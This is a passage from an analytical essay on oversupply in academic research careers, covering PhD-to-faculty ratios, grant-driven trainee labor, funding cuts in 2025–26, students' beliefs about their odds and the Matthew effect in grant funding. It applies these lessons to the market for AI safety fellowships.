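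By 2006 the market looked much better, with 284 PhDs and 129 tenure-track advertisements, or 2.2 PhDs per advertisement. Advertisements for postdoctoral and visiting jobs had also grown, from 200 in 1995 to 388, so there was more than one for every new PhD. The main obstacle was now finding a permanent job after the postdoc. Gibson (2001) had already observed in *The 2001 Astronomy Job Market* that almost every graduate who wanted a postdoc could find one, while there were about three PhDs for each permanent post.

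Counting advertisements makes the market look better than it is. When a professor moves from one university to another, the old post may be advertised as well, so one real vacancy can produce two or more advertisements. In addition, about 28 percent of the jobs advertised in 2006 were abroad. For these reasons, astronomy's 2.2 is not directly comparable with engineering's 8.1.

The ratio depends even more on who counts as an astronomer. In 1991 there were 30 tenure-track advertisements. Thronson modeled the surplus that year, counting only PhDs from astronomy departments, and found about 2.5 for each post. Physics departments also train many astrophysicists, and Metcalfe's wider count of dissertations gives a ratio of 7.8 for the same year. Thronson expected a wave of retirements to reduce the surplus for about ten years, until the young professors who replaced the retirees began to train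 their own students. Metcalfe judged that the data up to 2006 fit this forecast.

The national ratio can be especially misleading for a smaller country. Gibson reported that only 10 percent of Australia's astronomy graduates got permanent astronomy posts there, and advised the others to be prepared to emigrate. Those who found posts abroad count as surplus in the Australian figure, even though they became professional astronomers.

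Blackburn and colleagues found that the number of North American computer science PhDs grew by 7.0 percent a year between 2003 and 2014, while the number of tenure-track faculty grew by 1.4 percent a year. Over those 11 years, PhDs slightly more than doubled and faculty grew by about 17 percent, so the number of PhDs per faculty member rose by roughly 80 percent.

The figures from Roy and colleagues imply a smaller change, with R0 rising from about 7.0 in 2006–2009 to 7.8 in 2014–2017 for computer science departments in engineering schools, and from 6.9 to 8.6 for those elsewhere. Both accounts could be right if most of the increase came before 2006–2009, but the two surveys also cover different sets of departments. We can be fairly confident that competition for faculty posts increased, but less confident that it nearly doubled.

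### The newest counts

US universities awarded 58,131 research doctorates in 2024, up slightly from 57,806 the year before, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Science and engineering accounted for 45,929 of them, 65 percent more than in 2004, while doctorates in other subjects fell by 15 percent over the same period. The decline may be much steeper in the humanities. Sanchez (2026) reported in *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade* that the number of dissertations had dropped by 49 percent since 2015. The supply of PhDs can therefore shrink, but graduates' odds of getting a faculty post improve only if the number of posts falls more slowly.

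When they finished, 20,469 of the 2024 graduates had a definite US job other than a postdoc, and another 13,296 had a US postdoc. Of the non-postdoc jobs, 8,098 were with academic employers, about one for every seven doctorates awarded. This ratio is close to the one-in-eight odds in engineering partly by coincidence. The academic jobs include some at community colleges and research institutes, and not all of them are faculty posts, while many of the postdocs will apply for faculty posts later.

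The share of new PhDs who take academic jobs can fall even when the number who take them holds steady or rises. Among new PhDs in mathematics and statistics who had a US job other than a postdoc, the share in academia fell from 73 percent in 2004 to 39 percent in 2024. The number in academic jobs barely changed, from 256 to 260, while the total number in non-postdoc jobs nearly doubled. In computing, the share fell from 53 to 28 percent even though the number in academic jobs rose from 206 to 378.

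The market for new PhDs weakened between 2023 and 2024. The share of graduates with definite plans fell in every broad field of science and engineering, and the share of those taking jobs who went to companies has declined in each field since at least 2022. More graduates with definite plans became postdocs, especially in biology, computing and the physical sciences. The total number of postdocs rose by 6.1 percent to a record of nearly 70,000, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*. Universities also employed a record 35,142 other nonfaculty researchers with doctorates, 18.5 percent more than in 2020. These positions reduce the surplus of PhDs relative to all research jobs, but not relative to faculty posts.

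The number of biomedical postdocs fell from 40,970 in 2010 to 38,719 in 2013. *Biomedical science postdocs* (Garrison, Justement and Gerbi, 2015) called this decline the end of an era of expansion. The record total for 2024 covers all of science, engineering and health, so it does not show that this conclusion was wrong. Biology and clinical medicine together had 38,153 postdocs that year, but the categories have changed, so it is unclear whether biomedicine has resumed its growth.

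China now awards far more doctorates than the US. The technology news site IT之家 reported in *2025 年我国毕业博士生首次突破 10 万人* (2026) that the number of new doctoral graduates in China passed 100,000 for the first time in 2025, and that institutions there took on 13,000 new postdocs in the first half of 2026. These totals don't show whether a Chinese graduate is more or less likely than an American one to get a faculty post, because they don't include a matching count of faculty openings.

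In the US, the number of people starting full-time doctoral study in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9 percent in 2025, to about 46,000, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). Total doctoral enrollment still rose by 0.9 percent, because most students had started earlier. The 2025 entrants will probably not reach the job market until the early 2030s, and their smaller number may reduce competition only slightly. If engineering produced a tenth fewer PhDs for the same number of faculty posts, a graduate's chance of getting one would rise from 12.4 percent to just under 14 percent.

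## Why cheap trainee labor keeps the supply high

In the laboratory sciences, American universities admit roughly as many PhD students as their professors can pay for. Much of the money comes from research grants, so admissions depend more on this year's grants than on the jobs that will be open when the students finish.

A PI who wins a grant needs people to do the experiments. *Nature on science's perverse financial incentives* (2012), a post on the blog The Finch and Pea, quotes the economist Paula Stephan's estimate that postdocs earn half to two-thirds of a staff scientist's salary. PIs can also let postdocs go when budgets fall. Stephan did not think postdocs were cheap for society, which has spent years training them, but the PI who hires one doesn't pay for that training.

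PIs therefore hire trainees. Students and postdocs do the great majority of biomedical research, according to *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014), a much-discussed article by four senior biologists, including former NIH director Harold Varmus. This reliance on trainees helps explain why biomedicine's R0 is so far above one.

Universities also gain when a federal grant pays a professor's salary, because the agency adds a percentage for overheads, known as indirect costs. Universities can count debt payments on new laboratory buildings among those costs. Alberts and colleagues called these incentives perverse, because they encourage universities to put up buildings and fill them with professors whose salaries depend on grants. The Finch and Pea's *Economics does shape science* (2012) summarizes Stephan's comparison of such a university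 to a shopping mall owner who rents out attractive space and leaves the tenants to cover most of the costs. Each new professor has to win grants and needs students and postdocs to do the work.

Stephan's *The Endless Frontier* (2013) dates the change to the 1960s, when universities began pressing the federal government for more research money, including support for faculty salaries and research assistants. In the 1980s the NIH kept the number of students on its training grants almost constant, while the number it supported as research assistants on professors' grants more than doubled. This growth came from individual professors' hiring decisions, so no agency had to decide that biomedicine needed more students.

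In the 1990s a National Research Council committee recommended restraining the growth of life science PhD programs and giving students better information about their career prospects. Shirley Tilghman, who later co-wrote the 2014 article, chaired the committee. Programs kept growing, and universities made no effort to publish the information. Stephan explained that the advice went against the interests of PIs and universities, and that the committee had almost no power to change those interests. It could not, for example, make a lab's next grant depend on the careers of its former trainees.

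### How a temporary boom leaves a lasting surplus

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 professors, 50 retire each year and 400 students start a five-year PhD. Everyone finishes, so each year 400 graduates compete for 50 faculty posts. Then, for five years, a funder pays for 200 extra students in each entering class and supports them until they graduate. Universities expect the growth to last, so they create 20 additional faculty posts a year. When the funder stops paying for extra entrants, entering classes return to 400 and universities stop adding posts.

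| Period | Students starting each year | PhDs awarded each year | Faculty openings each year | Chance of a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 400 | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
| Years 1–5 | 600 | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |
| Years 6–10 | 400 | 600 | 50 | 8.3% |
| From year 11 | 400 | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |

From year 11 the yearly figures look normal again, but the boom has produced 1,000 additional PhDs and only 100 additional posts. The other 900 have to leave or wait, and those who wait as postdocs compete with later graduates. The odds also look best in years 1–5, when the large classes are entering.

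The 100 new professors want students too. If the funder keeps the intake at 400, 1,100 professors compete for money that used to support 1,000, and more of their applications fail. If it funds the new professors at the old rate, 440 students start each year. Once these larger classes begin to graduate, the chance of a post falls to 11.4 percent and stays there until the new professors start to retire.

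People waiting for other jobs also add to the supply of cheap labor. In a 1981 National Research Council study, about one in six postdocs had taken the position because no other job was available. Almost 40 percent of those who earned chemistry and physics doctorates in 1972 said they had extended their postdocs for lack of jobs.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Biomedicine went through such a boom. Congress raised the NIH's budget from about $13.7 billion in fiscal 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004, and then the growth stopped. Alberts and colleagues estimated that, after inflation, the NIH had at least 25 percent less to spend in 2014 than in 2003.

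Despite the extra money, Stephan found that grant success rates were no higher at the end of the doubling than before it, and considerably lower by 2009. Alberts and colleagues say the rate fell from around 30 percent of applications to the low teens. The share of PIs who win a grant is higher, because one PI can submit several applications. The doubling created jobs, but the supply of new PhDs grew faster. From 2002 on, fewer new life science PhDs had definite plans when they graduated, and more of them became postdocs.

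Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, asked whether enrollment had followed grant money or job prospects. They compared the number of new biomedical graduate students each year with biomedical scientists' pay and jobs that year and six years later, when the students would be finishing. For each additional student with NIH support, about one additional student entered graduate school that year. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1 percent relative to the alternatives, enrollment rose by about 3.4 percent. They found no relationship between enrollment and pay or jobs six years later.

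Students therefore seem to respond to the job market as it looks when they apply, a behavior economists call cobweb expectations. This could produce the boom in the worked example even if professors had no interest in cheap labor, because applicants would rush in during the good years.

The study covers a single boom, and its enrollment estimates are based on only eight yearly observations. One estimate, taken at face value, rules out enrollment responding nearly as strongly to future pay as to current pay, but relying on it would be unwise with so few years of data. The results also suggest that grants bring students into labs more reliably than they produce PhDs. When the share of students with NIH support rose by 1 percent, the rate at which that year's entrants completed PhDs six years later fell by nearly 2 percent. Labs may have admitted weaker students, or students with secure funding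 may have taken longer to finish.

The evidence is more mixed for postdocs. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that their number at US universities rose from 18,101 in 1979 to 68,500 in 2019, while the number of graduate students roughly doubled. Some of the increase comes from better counting. In several disciplines, universities that added postdocs also produced more research, which helps explain why PIs want them. But the link between biomedical funding and postdoc numbers broke down after 2010. In university-level data, research funding predicted the number of postdocs in chemistry, chemical engineering and psychology, but not in other fields. The grant mechanism therefore fits biomedicine up to about 2010 much better than all of science since then.

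### Foreign trainees

Poor job prospects would normally reduce the number of applicants until labs had to pay more. Alberts and colleagues argued that this does not happen in biomedicine because the work itself attracts people and because many foreign applicants compare a US career with worse prospects at home.

Foreign scientists also allow labs to expand without waiting for American students to finish. During the NIH doubling, PIs needed postdocs immediately, but a student who entered graduate school in 1998 would not have a PhD until about 2004. Blume-Kohout and Clack showed that temporary residents filled most of the new postdoc jobs. By the time the larger classes of American-trained PhDs graduated a few years later, growth had already stopped.

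PhD programs have come to depend on foreign students as well. According to NCSES, temporary visa holders accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in full-time doctoral enrollment in science, engineering and health between 2017 and 2024. When the pandemic closed borders in 2020, about 5,900 fewer of them started doctorates than the year before, while only about 570 more citizens and permanent residents did. Universities had little time to recruit replacements, so the 2020 drop is weak evidence of what would happen if foreign students stayed away for a decade. In that case, labs might have to raise pay, hire permanent staff or do less research.

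### The case for training PhDs who leave academia

Universities reply that the country needs these graduates even if academia does not. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, argue that fewer doctorates would mean fewer innovators, fewer medical breakthroughs and a weaker position against China. They work for the Association of American Universities (AAU), whose members employ many of these students. Some of their arguments are reasons to want trainee labor regardless of what happens to the trainees afterward, because they concern work that students do before they graduate, such as running experiments and teaching undergraduates.

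Alberts and colleagues agreed that scientific training was valuable outside academia, in policy, business, law, writing and teaching. They noted that about half the scientists who took a well-known one-year government fellowship had stayed in policy. But such openings numbered in the low hundreds a year, while biology alone produced 8,000 new PhDs. They also doubted that people heading for these careers needed a postdoc, and wanted more master's programs that combine science with management.

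The economy may well need more PhDs than there are faculty posts, as computer science suggests, but research budgets are not set to meet that need. If grants determine how many people a field trains, the number will match employers' demand only by chance, and it could as easily be too low as too high.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

If grants drive admissions, intake should fall when the money stops growing. Both happened in the 1970s. Federal spending on university research had grown fivefold between 1958 and 1968, but rose by only 5 percent in real terms over the next decade. According to Stephan, the number of PhDs awarded peaked at almost 14,000 in 1971 and did not reach that level again until 1987. It fell by 60 percent in physics and 30 percent in chemistry, but only modestly in biology. The period is a poor test, though, because jobs for scientists were also scarce and the government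 had ended draft deferments for graduate students.

A better test began in 2025, when the Trump administration started terminating research grants and proposed deep cuts to science budgets. By April 10, 2026, the NIH had terminated 1,392 awards with about $539 million unspent, although some grantees later got their funding back (周, 2026, *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*).

The number of new doctoral students nationwide then fell by 9.9 percent in fall 2025. In April, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) had projected that the number of first-year physics graduate students would fall by about 13 percent, and it later estimated the drop at 7 to 9 percent. The drop may have been smaller partly because departments had made most of their offers before the uncertainty peaked. The University of Pennsylvania took 527 new doctoral students, a fifth fewer than the year before, according to The Philadelphia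 Inquirer (2025). *NIH grants plummeted $2.3 billion in Trump's first months*, by Molteni, Parker and Wosen, gives figures for biomedical PhD programs at 16 institutions. Ten had reduced their intake by about a third on average, and six reported little or no change. One medical school withdrew all 65 of its provisional offers.

The decline continued. Miller and Smith report that 55 major research universities accepted 15 percent fewer doctoral applicants for fall 2026 than for fall 2025.

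Visa policy is a competing explanation for the national drop in 2025, since temporary visa holders accounted for about three-quarters of it. But the number of citizens and permanent residents starting doctorates also fell, by 4.4 percent, and they did not seem to be losing interest in graduate school. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reported that 19,903 fewer temporary visa holders began full-time master's degrees. The total number of new master's students fell by less, so the number of citizens and permanent residents among them must have risen, by about 7 percent. Master's students mostly pay their own way, so their places depend much less on grants.

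The universities in the AAU data also received 3 percent more doctoral applications from domestic students for 2026 but cut domestic admissions. This is the best evidence that money limits the number of places, because cobweb expectations cannot explain the cut.

Departments also cited uncertain funding. The biology program at the University of California, San Diego normally aims for 25 new students but cut eight places for this reason, according to The Scientist's *US Universities Reduce PhD Admissions in Response to Federal Funding Cuts*. The Transmitter's *Amid uncertainty, U.S. graduate neuroscience programs adapt* (2026) surveyed 50 program directors and found that placing new students in labs was a major concern. Some universities now let departments admit only students they already have the funds to support.

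Universities respond to the money they expect as well as the money they have, because a new student needs support for five or six years. Admissions fell much further than budgets did. Congress cut the National Science Foundation's budget for 2026 by only 0.9 percent, though the administration has since proposed a cut of about 55 percent for 2027.

However, Wosen, in *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil*, found no overall decline in biomedical enrollment in 2025. Total enrollment can rise even while fewer new students enter, though, and the president of the Council of Graduate Schools expected the fall 2026 figures to give a clearer picture.

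A smaller intake may not improve graduates' odds. Grants also pay for postdocs and help new professors set up their labs, so the cuts mean fewer jobs as well as fewer future competitors.

### Who gains from AI safety trainees

A large pool of newcomers could help AI safety mentors staff their projects and help programs choose stronger fellows. Employers also benefit, because donors often pay for the months in which employers assess candidates.

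The fellowship mentor is the closest counterpart to a PI. A PI pays students from a grant and gets several years of work from each of them, while a mentor usually pays nothing from the project's own budget but spends time on supervision. Alberts and colleagues noted that even beginning PhD students often need considerable time to become productive. A fellow who stays for three months may leave at about the time they become productive, so short programs give a mentor little useful work. Extensions of six months or more give the mentor more work for the time spent supervising.

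The best-funded fellows are not especially cheap either. MATS offered $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals. Over a full year, the pay alone would come to $76,800, which is more than the median postdoc earns and about twice what a graduate student earns, though probably less than half of what a leading AI company pays its technical staff. Participants in unpaid part-time programs such as SPAR are cheaper, but they are also the least experienced.

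AI safety research does not seem to depend on low-paid newcomers the way biomedical research does. Most biomedical experiments would stop if every student and postdoc left, whereas salaried AI safety researchers at AI companies and government institutes could carry on without fellows. Small nonprofits and independent mentors without staff might lose much of their output. One could measure a mentor's dependence on fellows by counting how many of the mentor's papers have fellows as first authors and checking whether the mentor publishes less in periods without fellows.

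Another difference is that most of the surplus in AI safety consists of applicants the programs reject, who do no work for mentors. In biomedicine, many of the people who will never get a faculty post spend years working in a PI's lab, and the PI benefits from their labor. Demand for cheap labor may help explain how many AI safety fellowships exist, but it cannot explain why so many people apply for them.

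Donors could still repeat the NIH's mistake by funding many more fellowships over a few years without also funding jobs for the fellows afterward. But because fellowships are much shorter than PhDs, the surplus would appear within months. Donors would see it sooner than the NIH did and could cut the next intake before several more large classes entered.

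## Why people enter research careers with poor odds

PIs may want more trainees than universities will ever promote, but nobody has to take the job. Sauermann and Roach (2016) reported in *Why pursue the postdoc path?* that 74 percent of the US life science students in one large survey who had finished their PhDs by 2013 had gone on to a postdoc. Few of them could expect a faculty post. Some may not have known the odds. Others may have liked research enough to accept the pay, planned to leave if things went badly, or seen no better option.

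| Explanation | What would support it | What might change people's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the odds | Forecasts exceed results, and accurate figures put people off | Published placement records |
| A taste for research | The same person accepts less money for a job with more scientific freedom | Research jobs elsewhere that offer similar freedom |
| An option to drop later | People leave soon after bad news about their own prospects | Earlier feedback and easier exits |
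| No clear alternative | People who have looked into other careers are less likely to enter | Internships, contacts and information about other jobs |

The option to quit early can make a bad bet worth taking. Suppose that trying for a faculty post costs 10 a year for five years, and that the post is worth 300 more than the next-best job. With a 10 percent chance of success, someone who commits to all five years gains 30 on average and pays 50. Now suppose that after one year, three-quarters of entrants learn that they have no chance and leave. The rest have a 40 percent chance, so the overall odds are still 10 percent. But the average cost falls to 20, which is less than the average gain of 30, so entering makes sense. This holds only if the first year is informative and people act on what they learn.

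### What students believe about their chances

For *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (2021), Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj emailed 9,141 graduate students at leading US chemistry departments in fall 2017 and received 1,330 replies. On average, respondents gave themselves a 24 percent chance of getting a tenure-track post at a research-intensive US university. The historical share was about 5 percent.

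The students rated their classmates' chances just as highly, at 24.5 percent, so vanity alone does not explain their optimism. Fewer than 30 percent of them estimated that 10 percent or less of their classmates would succeed, which was the correct range for every department in the study. Only 15 percent of the students replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on academic careers. That could justify some optimism about their own chances, but not their overestimate of their classmates' chances.

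Students' expectations about publishing were even less accurate. Of the students who thought they had at least an even chance of publishing a first-author paper in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell* before graduating, 4.6 percent did so, according to UMass Amherst.

Postdocs seem much better informed. In 2013, Sauermann and Roach surveyed life science postdocs, who estimated that 14.75 percent of PhDs in their field held a tenure-track post five years after graduating. The latest official figure at the time was 14.3 percent. Some who wanted faculty posts were still overconfident about their own chances.

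People may learn the odds during the PhD. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, followed 854 students at 39 US universities for three years. Among those initially interested in an academic career, the average estimate of a PhD's chance of finding a research faculty job fell from 49 percent to about a third. In the chemistry survey, too, first- and second-year students were the most optimistic. The surveys covered different fields and used different questions, so the figures of 49, 24.5 and 14.75 percent can't be read as a single trend. Still, false beliefs seem to explain starting a PhD better than they explain taking a postdoc afterward.

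### Telling students the odds

Ganguli and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether accurate figures would change students' plans. They sorted departments of similar rank into groups of three. In each group, every respondent in one department received a link to a website that listed the share of each department's graduates who had become professors, while respondents in a second department received no link. The third department was a pilot for a different study, and the researchers excluded it from the main analysis.

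A year later, students who had received the link had lowered their estimates of their own chances by 3.8 percentage points more than the control group. The most optimistic students changed their estimates the most. The link had no clear effect on what students believed about their classmates, even though that was the subject of the website. It also made a faculty career seem more attractive, perhaps because people value what is hard to get. The published version, *Chasing the academic dream* (2022), reports that students who received the link were still as likely as the others to take a postdoc.

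This was a weak treatment, though. The researchers could confirm only that at least 35 percent of the students who were sent the link visited the website. If the whole effect came from those visitors, they lowered their estimates by at most about 11 points, which would still leave the average student far too hopeful. The experiment therefore shows that emailing a link doesn't keep chemists out of postdocs, but accurate beliefs still might. Everyone in the experiment had already started a PhD, so it couldn't test whether the same figures would deter applicants.

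Sauermann and Roach's 2010 survey gives another reason to doubt that warnings would reduce the number of postdocs. Among the 5,928 students in the survey, those who thought academic jobs were scarce were no less likely to plan a postdoc. But students who believed their preferred job required more years of postdoctoral work were much more likely to plan one. People may respond to a crowded market by training for longer instead of leaving.

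### Accepting lower pay to do science

Students say they enter because they like research. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey of PhD students, 76 percent of those in the US gave continuing in research as a main reason for enrolling, and 45 percent gave an academic career (Powell 2025, *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*). Evidence that people give up money to do research would be stronger than these stated reasons.

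The economist Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would be misleading, because the best ones may get both more money and more freedom. Jobs that gave the biologists more scope to take part in science, for instance by publishing, paid less. This held even when he left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person.

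Job offers show what employers pay for, but not how much each scientist values publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in whether they allowed publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates and found that some would not give up publishing at virtually any price. Yet over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top universities, wanted more money to stop publishing.

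Stern's result is therefore an average over people who differ greatly. It also doesn't isolate a love of science. Publications help scientists get their next job, so a biologist who takes a pay cut in order to publish may only want a better chance in a later competition. Asking scientists near retirement would be one way to separate the two motives, since publishing can do little for their future careers.

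Preferences seem to affect where people end up. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that students who preferred industry cared more about salary and had less taste for academic science. *Academia or Industry?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024) reports preliminary results from a survey that followed more than 3,000 doctorates into employment. Earlier career preferences, not ability, separated those who went into industry from those who got tenure-track posts, but among those who stayed in academia, ability strongly predicted who got such a post. If this holds up, many who leave for companies did not lose the contest for tenure-track posts, and those who did lose are more likely to be in academic jobs off the tenure track.

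### Keeping options open, or having nowhere else to go

Many students change their minds about faculty careers. Roach and Sauermann followed 854 students, 80 percent of whom started out interested in a research faculty career. Three years later, 55 percent of the whole group were still interested, 25 percent had lost interest, and 5 percent had gained it. Students were told to ignore whether jobs were available, so that those who still wanted a faculty post but didn't expect to get one would count as interested.

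Students who lost interest and students who kept it differed in their attitude to the work. The share who found basic research interesting fell from 87 to 53 percent among those who lost interest, but stayed at 92 percent among the others. Those who lost interest also came to care less about choosing their own projects, and their confidence in their ability did not grow as the others' did. Worsening odds did not explain who lost interest, since both groups had become gloomier about the job market, by 20 points among those who lost interest and 16 among those who kept it, a difference that could easily be chance.

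This supports part of the option explanation, because people used the PhD to find out whether the career suited them. But students who lost interest did not necessarily leave, and learning that jobs were scarce did not make students stop wanting one. In Sauermann and Roach's postdoc survey, students who said they were determined to keep trying until they succeeded were also more likely to plan a postdoc, though the option to quit has little value for someone who never gives up. A postdoc may have a different option value for some foreign students, since those unsure whether to stay in the US were more likely to plan one than those who intended to leave.

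The same survey is good evidence that many people take postdocs by default. Over a third of the students who planned one did not rate a research professorship as their most attractive career. In the life sciences, 78 percent believed that a research job in industry required at least a year of postdoctoral work, though there was little evidence on whether it helped. Students who had thought more about their careers were less likely to plan a postdoc. People who became postdocs without planning to most often did so because they had difficulty finding another job.

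Life science postdocs felt better informed about academic research careers than about the alternatives. Only 4 percent felt a severe lack of information about academic research careers, compared with 34 percent for careers at established companies and 44 percent for careers outside research.

Supervisors may be part of the reason people enter research careers with poor odds. Sauermann and Roach (2012) surveyed 4,109 students for *Science PhD Career Preferences* and found that labs and departments encouraged research professorships far more strongly than any other career. The gap was especially large in the life sciences, where the chance of a faculty post was lowest. More recently, 74 percent of US students in Powell's data said their supervisor was open to their leaving academia, but only 38 percent said their supervisor had useful advice about it. In the UK, 27 percent said their supervisor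 had useful advice, according to Fawcett (2026) in *More than academia*.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Students still prefer academia to other sectors. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 52 percent of 3,785 students worldwide ranked it first among five sectors, up from 48 percent in 2022. Fawcett suggests that British students may be turning away from academic careers, but warns that the survey questions she compares differed. In 2025, 46 percent of the 201 British respondents ranked academia first, while in 2019, 67 percent had called an academic research career likely. A student could think an academic career likely and still prefer industry, so there may not have been a decline.

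Of the 108 British students who preferred another sector, 62 percent blamed the funding climate and 48 percent the competition for jobs. Only 24 percent said that an academic research career didn't interest them. Roach and Sauermann found that the job market had little to do with lost interest, but they had told people to ignore the availability of jobs when saying where they would like to work. *Nature* gave no such instruction, which may explain the apparent contradiction.

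A sudden shock can change career intentions much more than a table of placement rates can. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 young US biomedical scientists shortly after the funding changes of early 2025 and found that barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 points from what they remembered feeling six months earlier. Times Higher Education's *Physics postdocs ‘losing faith in UK careers’ after STFC cuts* (2026) reported that, after cuts to British physics funding, only 8 percent of early-career researchers in particle physics, astrophysics and nuclear science would advise others to pursue an academic career in Britain. Neither survey shows how many people will leave, and the American one can't separate the effect of worse odds from that of political anger or fear for a current salary.

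Publishing the odds helps only people who misjudge them, and the best time to reach those people is probably before the PhD. Michael Roach doubts that even informing them then would work, because students start PhDs out of a passion for research. He thinks career information would be more useful to people deciding on a postdoc, according to Georgia Tech. The evidence suggests that information about other jobs would help them more than further warnings about faculty posts. Ganguli and colleagues piloted a link to profiles of chemists in industry, government and academia, but they have reported no results from it. Someone who knows the odds and likes the work doesn't need more information. A higher postdoc salary would reduce the income that person gives up, though it would also attract more people.

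### Why people enter AI safety

No comparable survey appears to have asked people entering AI safety about their odds, reasons and alternatives and then followed them. The nearest evidence comes from the interviews with mid-career professionals who found the move complicated. Those interviews covered 18 people trying to enter the field and seven who run organizations or work on recruitment.

The entrants said they were worried about catastrophic and existential risk and wanted to use their experience on something that mattered. Some felt a responsibility that had grown stronger because they were parents or worked close to the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Another built tools for evaluating AI at night and on weekends without pay, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. Most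 of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they are probably more committed, and perhaps more frustrated, than the average applicant. They may also have little in common with a 23-year-old applying for a research fellowship.

Moral urgency, like a taste for research, leads people to accept low pay and long odds. But someone who loves research loses something when another person gets the job, while someone who wants AI to go well loses much less if the successful candidate is at least as good. People with purely moral motives should therefore be quite willing to step aside for better candidates, and should care a great deal about whether they add anything. Researchers could test this by asking rejected applicants whether they would rather have the job themselves or see a slightly stronger candidate get it.

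Belief in short timelines, meaning that AI will become transformative within a few years, makes immediate work seem more valuable and a later salary less important, which could justify leaving a good job now. But it also weakens the case for long training and repeated attempts, because someone who succeeds in the fourth year may be too late. If this belief drives entry, people who expect transformative AI soonest should favor the quickest routes and give up on slow ones early. It would not explain why someone with short timelines spends years on successive fellowships.

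Some people may also enter AI safety because they misjudge their odds. The field has advertised for more people, and a newcomer could easily hear that as a promise of jobs. One interviewee described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand", which suggests that even people deep into the process couldn't estimate their chances. Fellowship programs could measure this with little effort by asking on the application form how likely applicants think they are to have a full-time job within two years, then checking how many do.

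For seven of the interviewees, carrying on no longer seemed sustainable, and several had turned to projects of their own. That looks like people using an option to leave. But organizations often gave rejected candidates little or no explanation. In the worked example above, entering is worthwhile only because people with no chance find that out in the first year. Someone who applies for months and is rejected without explanation has spent that year but learned much less from it.

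A lack of alternatives may matter more now than it used to. Some interviewees linked the rise in applicants to recent upheaval in government, nonprofit and technology jobs, which had left experienced people looking for work with a mission. This explanation is much less convincing for machine learning engineers with other offers. Stern's method would suit that group well. Comparing the salaries that AI companies and safety nonprofits offer the same engineer would show how much those who choose the nonprofit give up.

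## The Matthew effect: how early recognition brings later rewards

People who enter research despite poor odds often judge their prospects by their first results, such as a grant or a fellowship. An early win may be a sign of ability, but even if two newcomers are equally good, the one who happens to win a first grant may find it easier to get a second.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in his 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more. He relied on interviews with Nobel laureates, many of whom thought that famous scientists, themselves included, got too much credit. He defined the effect as well-known scientists getting more recognition than unknown ones for comparable contributions. It happens mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist write a paper together or make the same discovery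 independently. Researchers now use the term more broadly, for the tendency of recognition and resources to go to those who already have them, beyond what their work merits.

The Matthew effect can start even when nobody misjudges the candidates. When the number of prizes is fixed, some people as good as the winners will miss out, and from then on only the winners have the title. The French Academy, for example, has 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière and Proust never held one. Merton called their position "the 41st chair".

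Merton also saw a benefit in the effect, since a famous name helped readers find work that was probably important. Studies at the time found that any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. But relying on names can also lead people to badly misjudge work. A committee of the British Association once rejected a manuscript that was missing its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it.

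### Separating the effect from talent and better work

A scientist who wins one grant at 30 and another at 40 may simply be better than the competition. Or the first grant may have paid for equipment and assistants that helped the scientist do better work and deserve the second. In both cases, early winners keep winning, as they would under a Matthew effect.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff helps separate these explanations. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so the two groups should be about equally good. If later success rises gradually with the original score, lasting differences in talent could explain it, but a jump at the cutoff must be due to the grant itself. Researchers can then check whether the winners' work also improved.

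| Explanation | Does later output jump at the cutoff? | Does later funding jump at the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences in talent | No | No |
| Better work made possible by the grant | Yes | Yes |
| Matthew effect | No | Yes |

The method measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. An outstanding applicant might have recovered easily from a rejection, and a very weak one might have gained nothing from a grant.

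### Dutch grants for recent PhDs

The main Dutch research funder, NWO, offers recent PhDs the €250,000 Veni grant. Every winner has a higher score than every loser, so the cutoff is unusually clean. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the narrow winners, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant of up to €800,000, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Applicants at other neighboring ranks did not differ in this way.

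After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more than the narrow losers from four major Dutch and European grants, not counting the Veni itself. This gap was 40 percent of the €450,000 difference between the best and worst applicants. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

The winners' publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff, so better research does not seem to explain their advantage. The winners may still have had more time to write a good second proposal, which publication and citation counts would not show.

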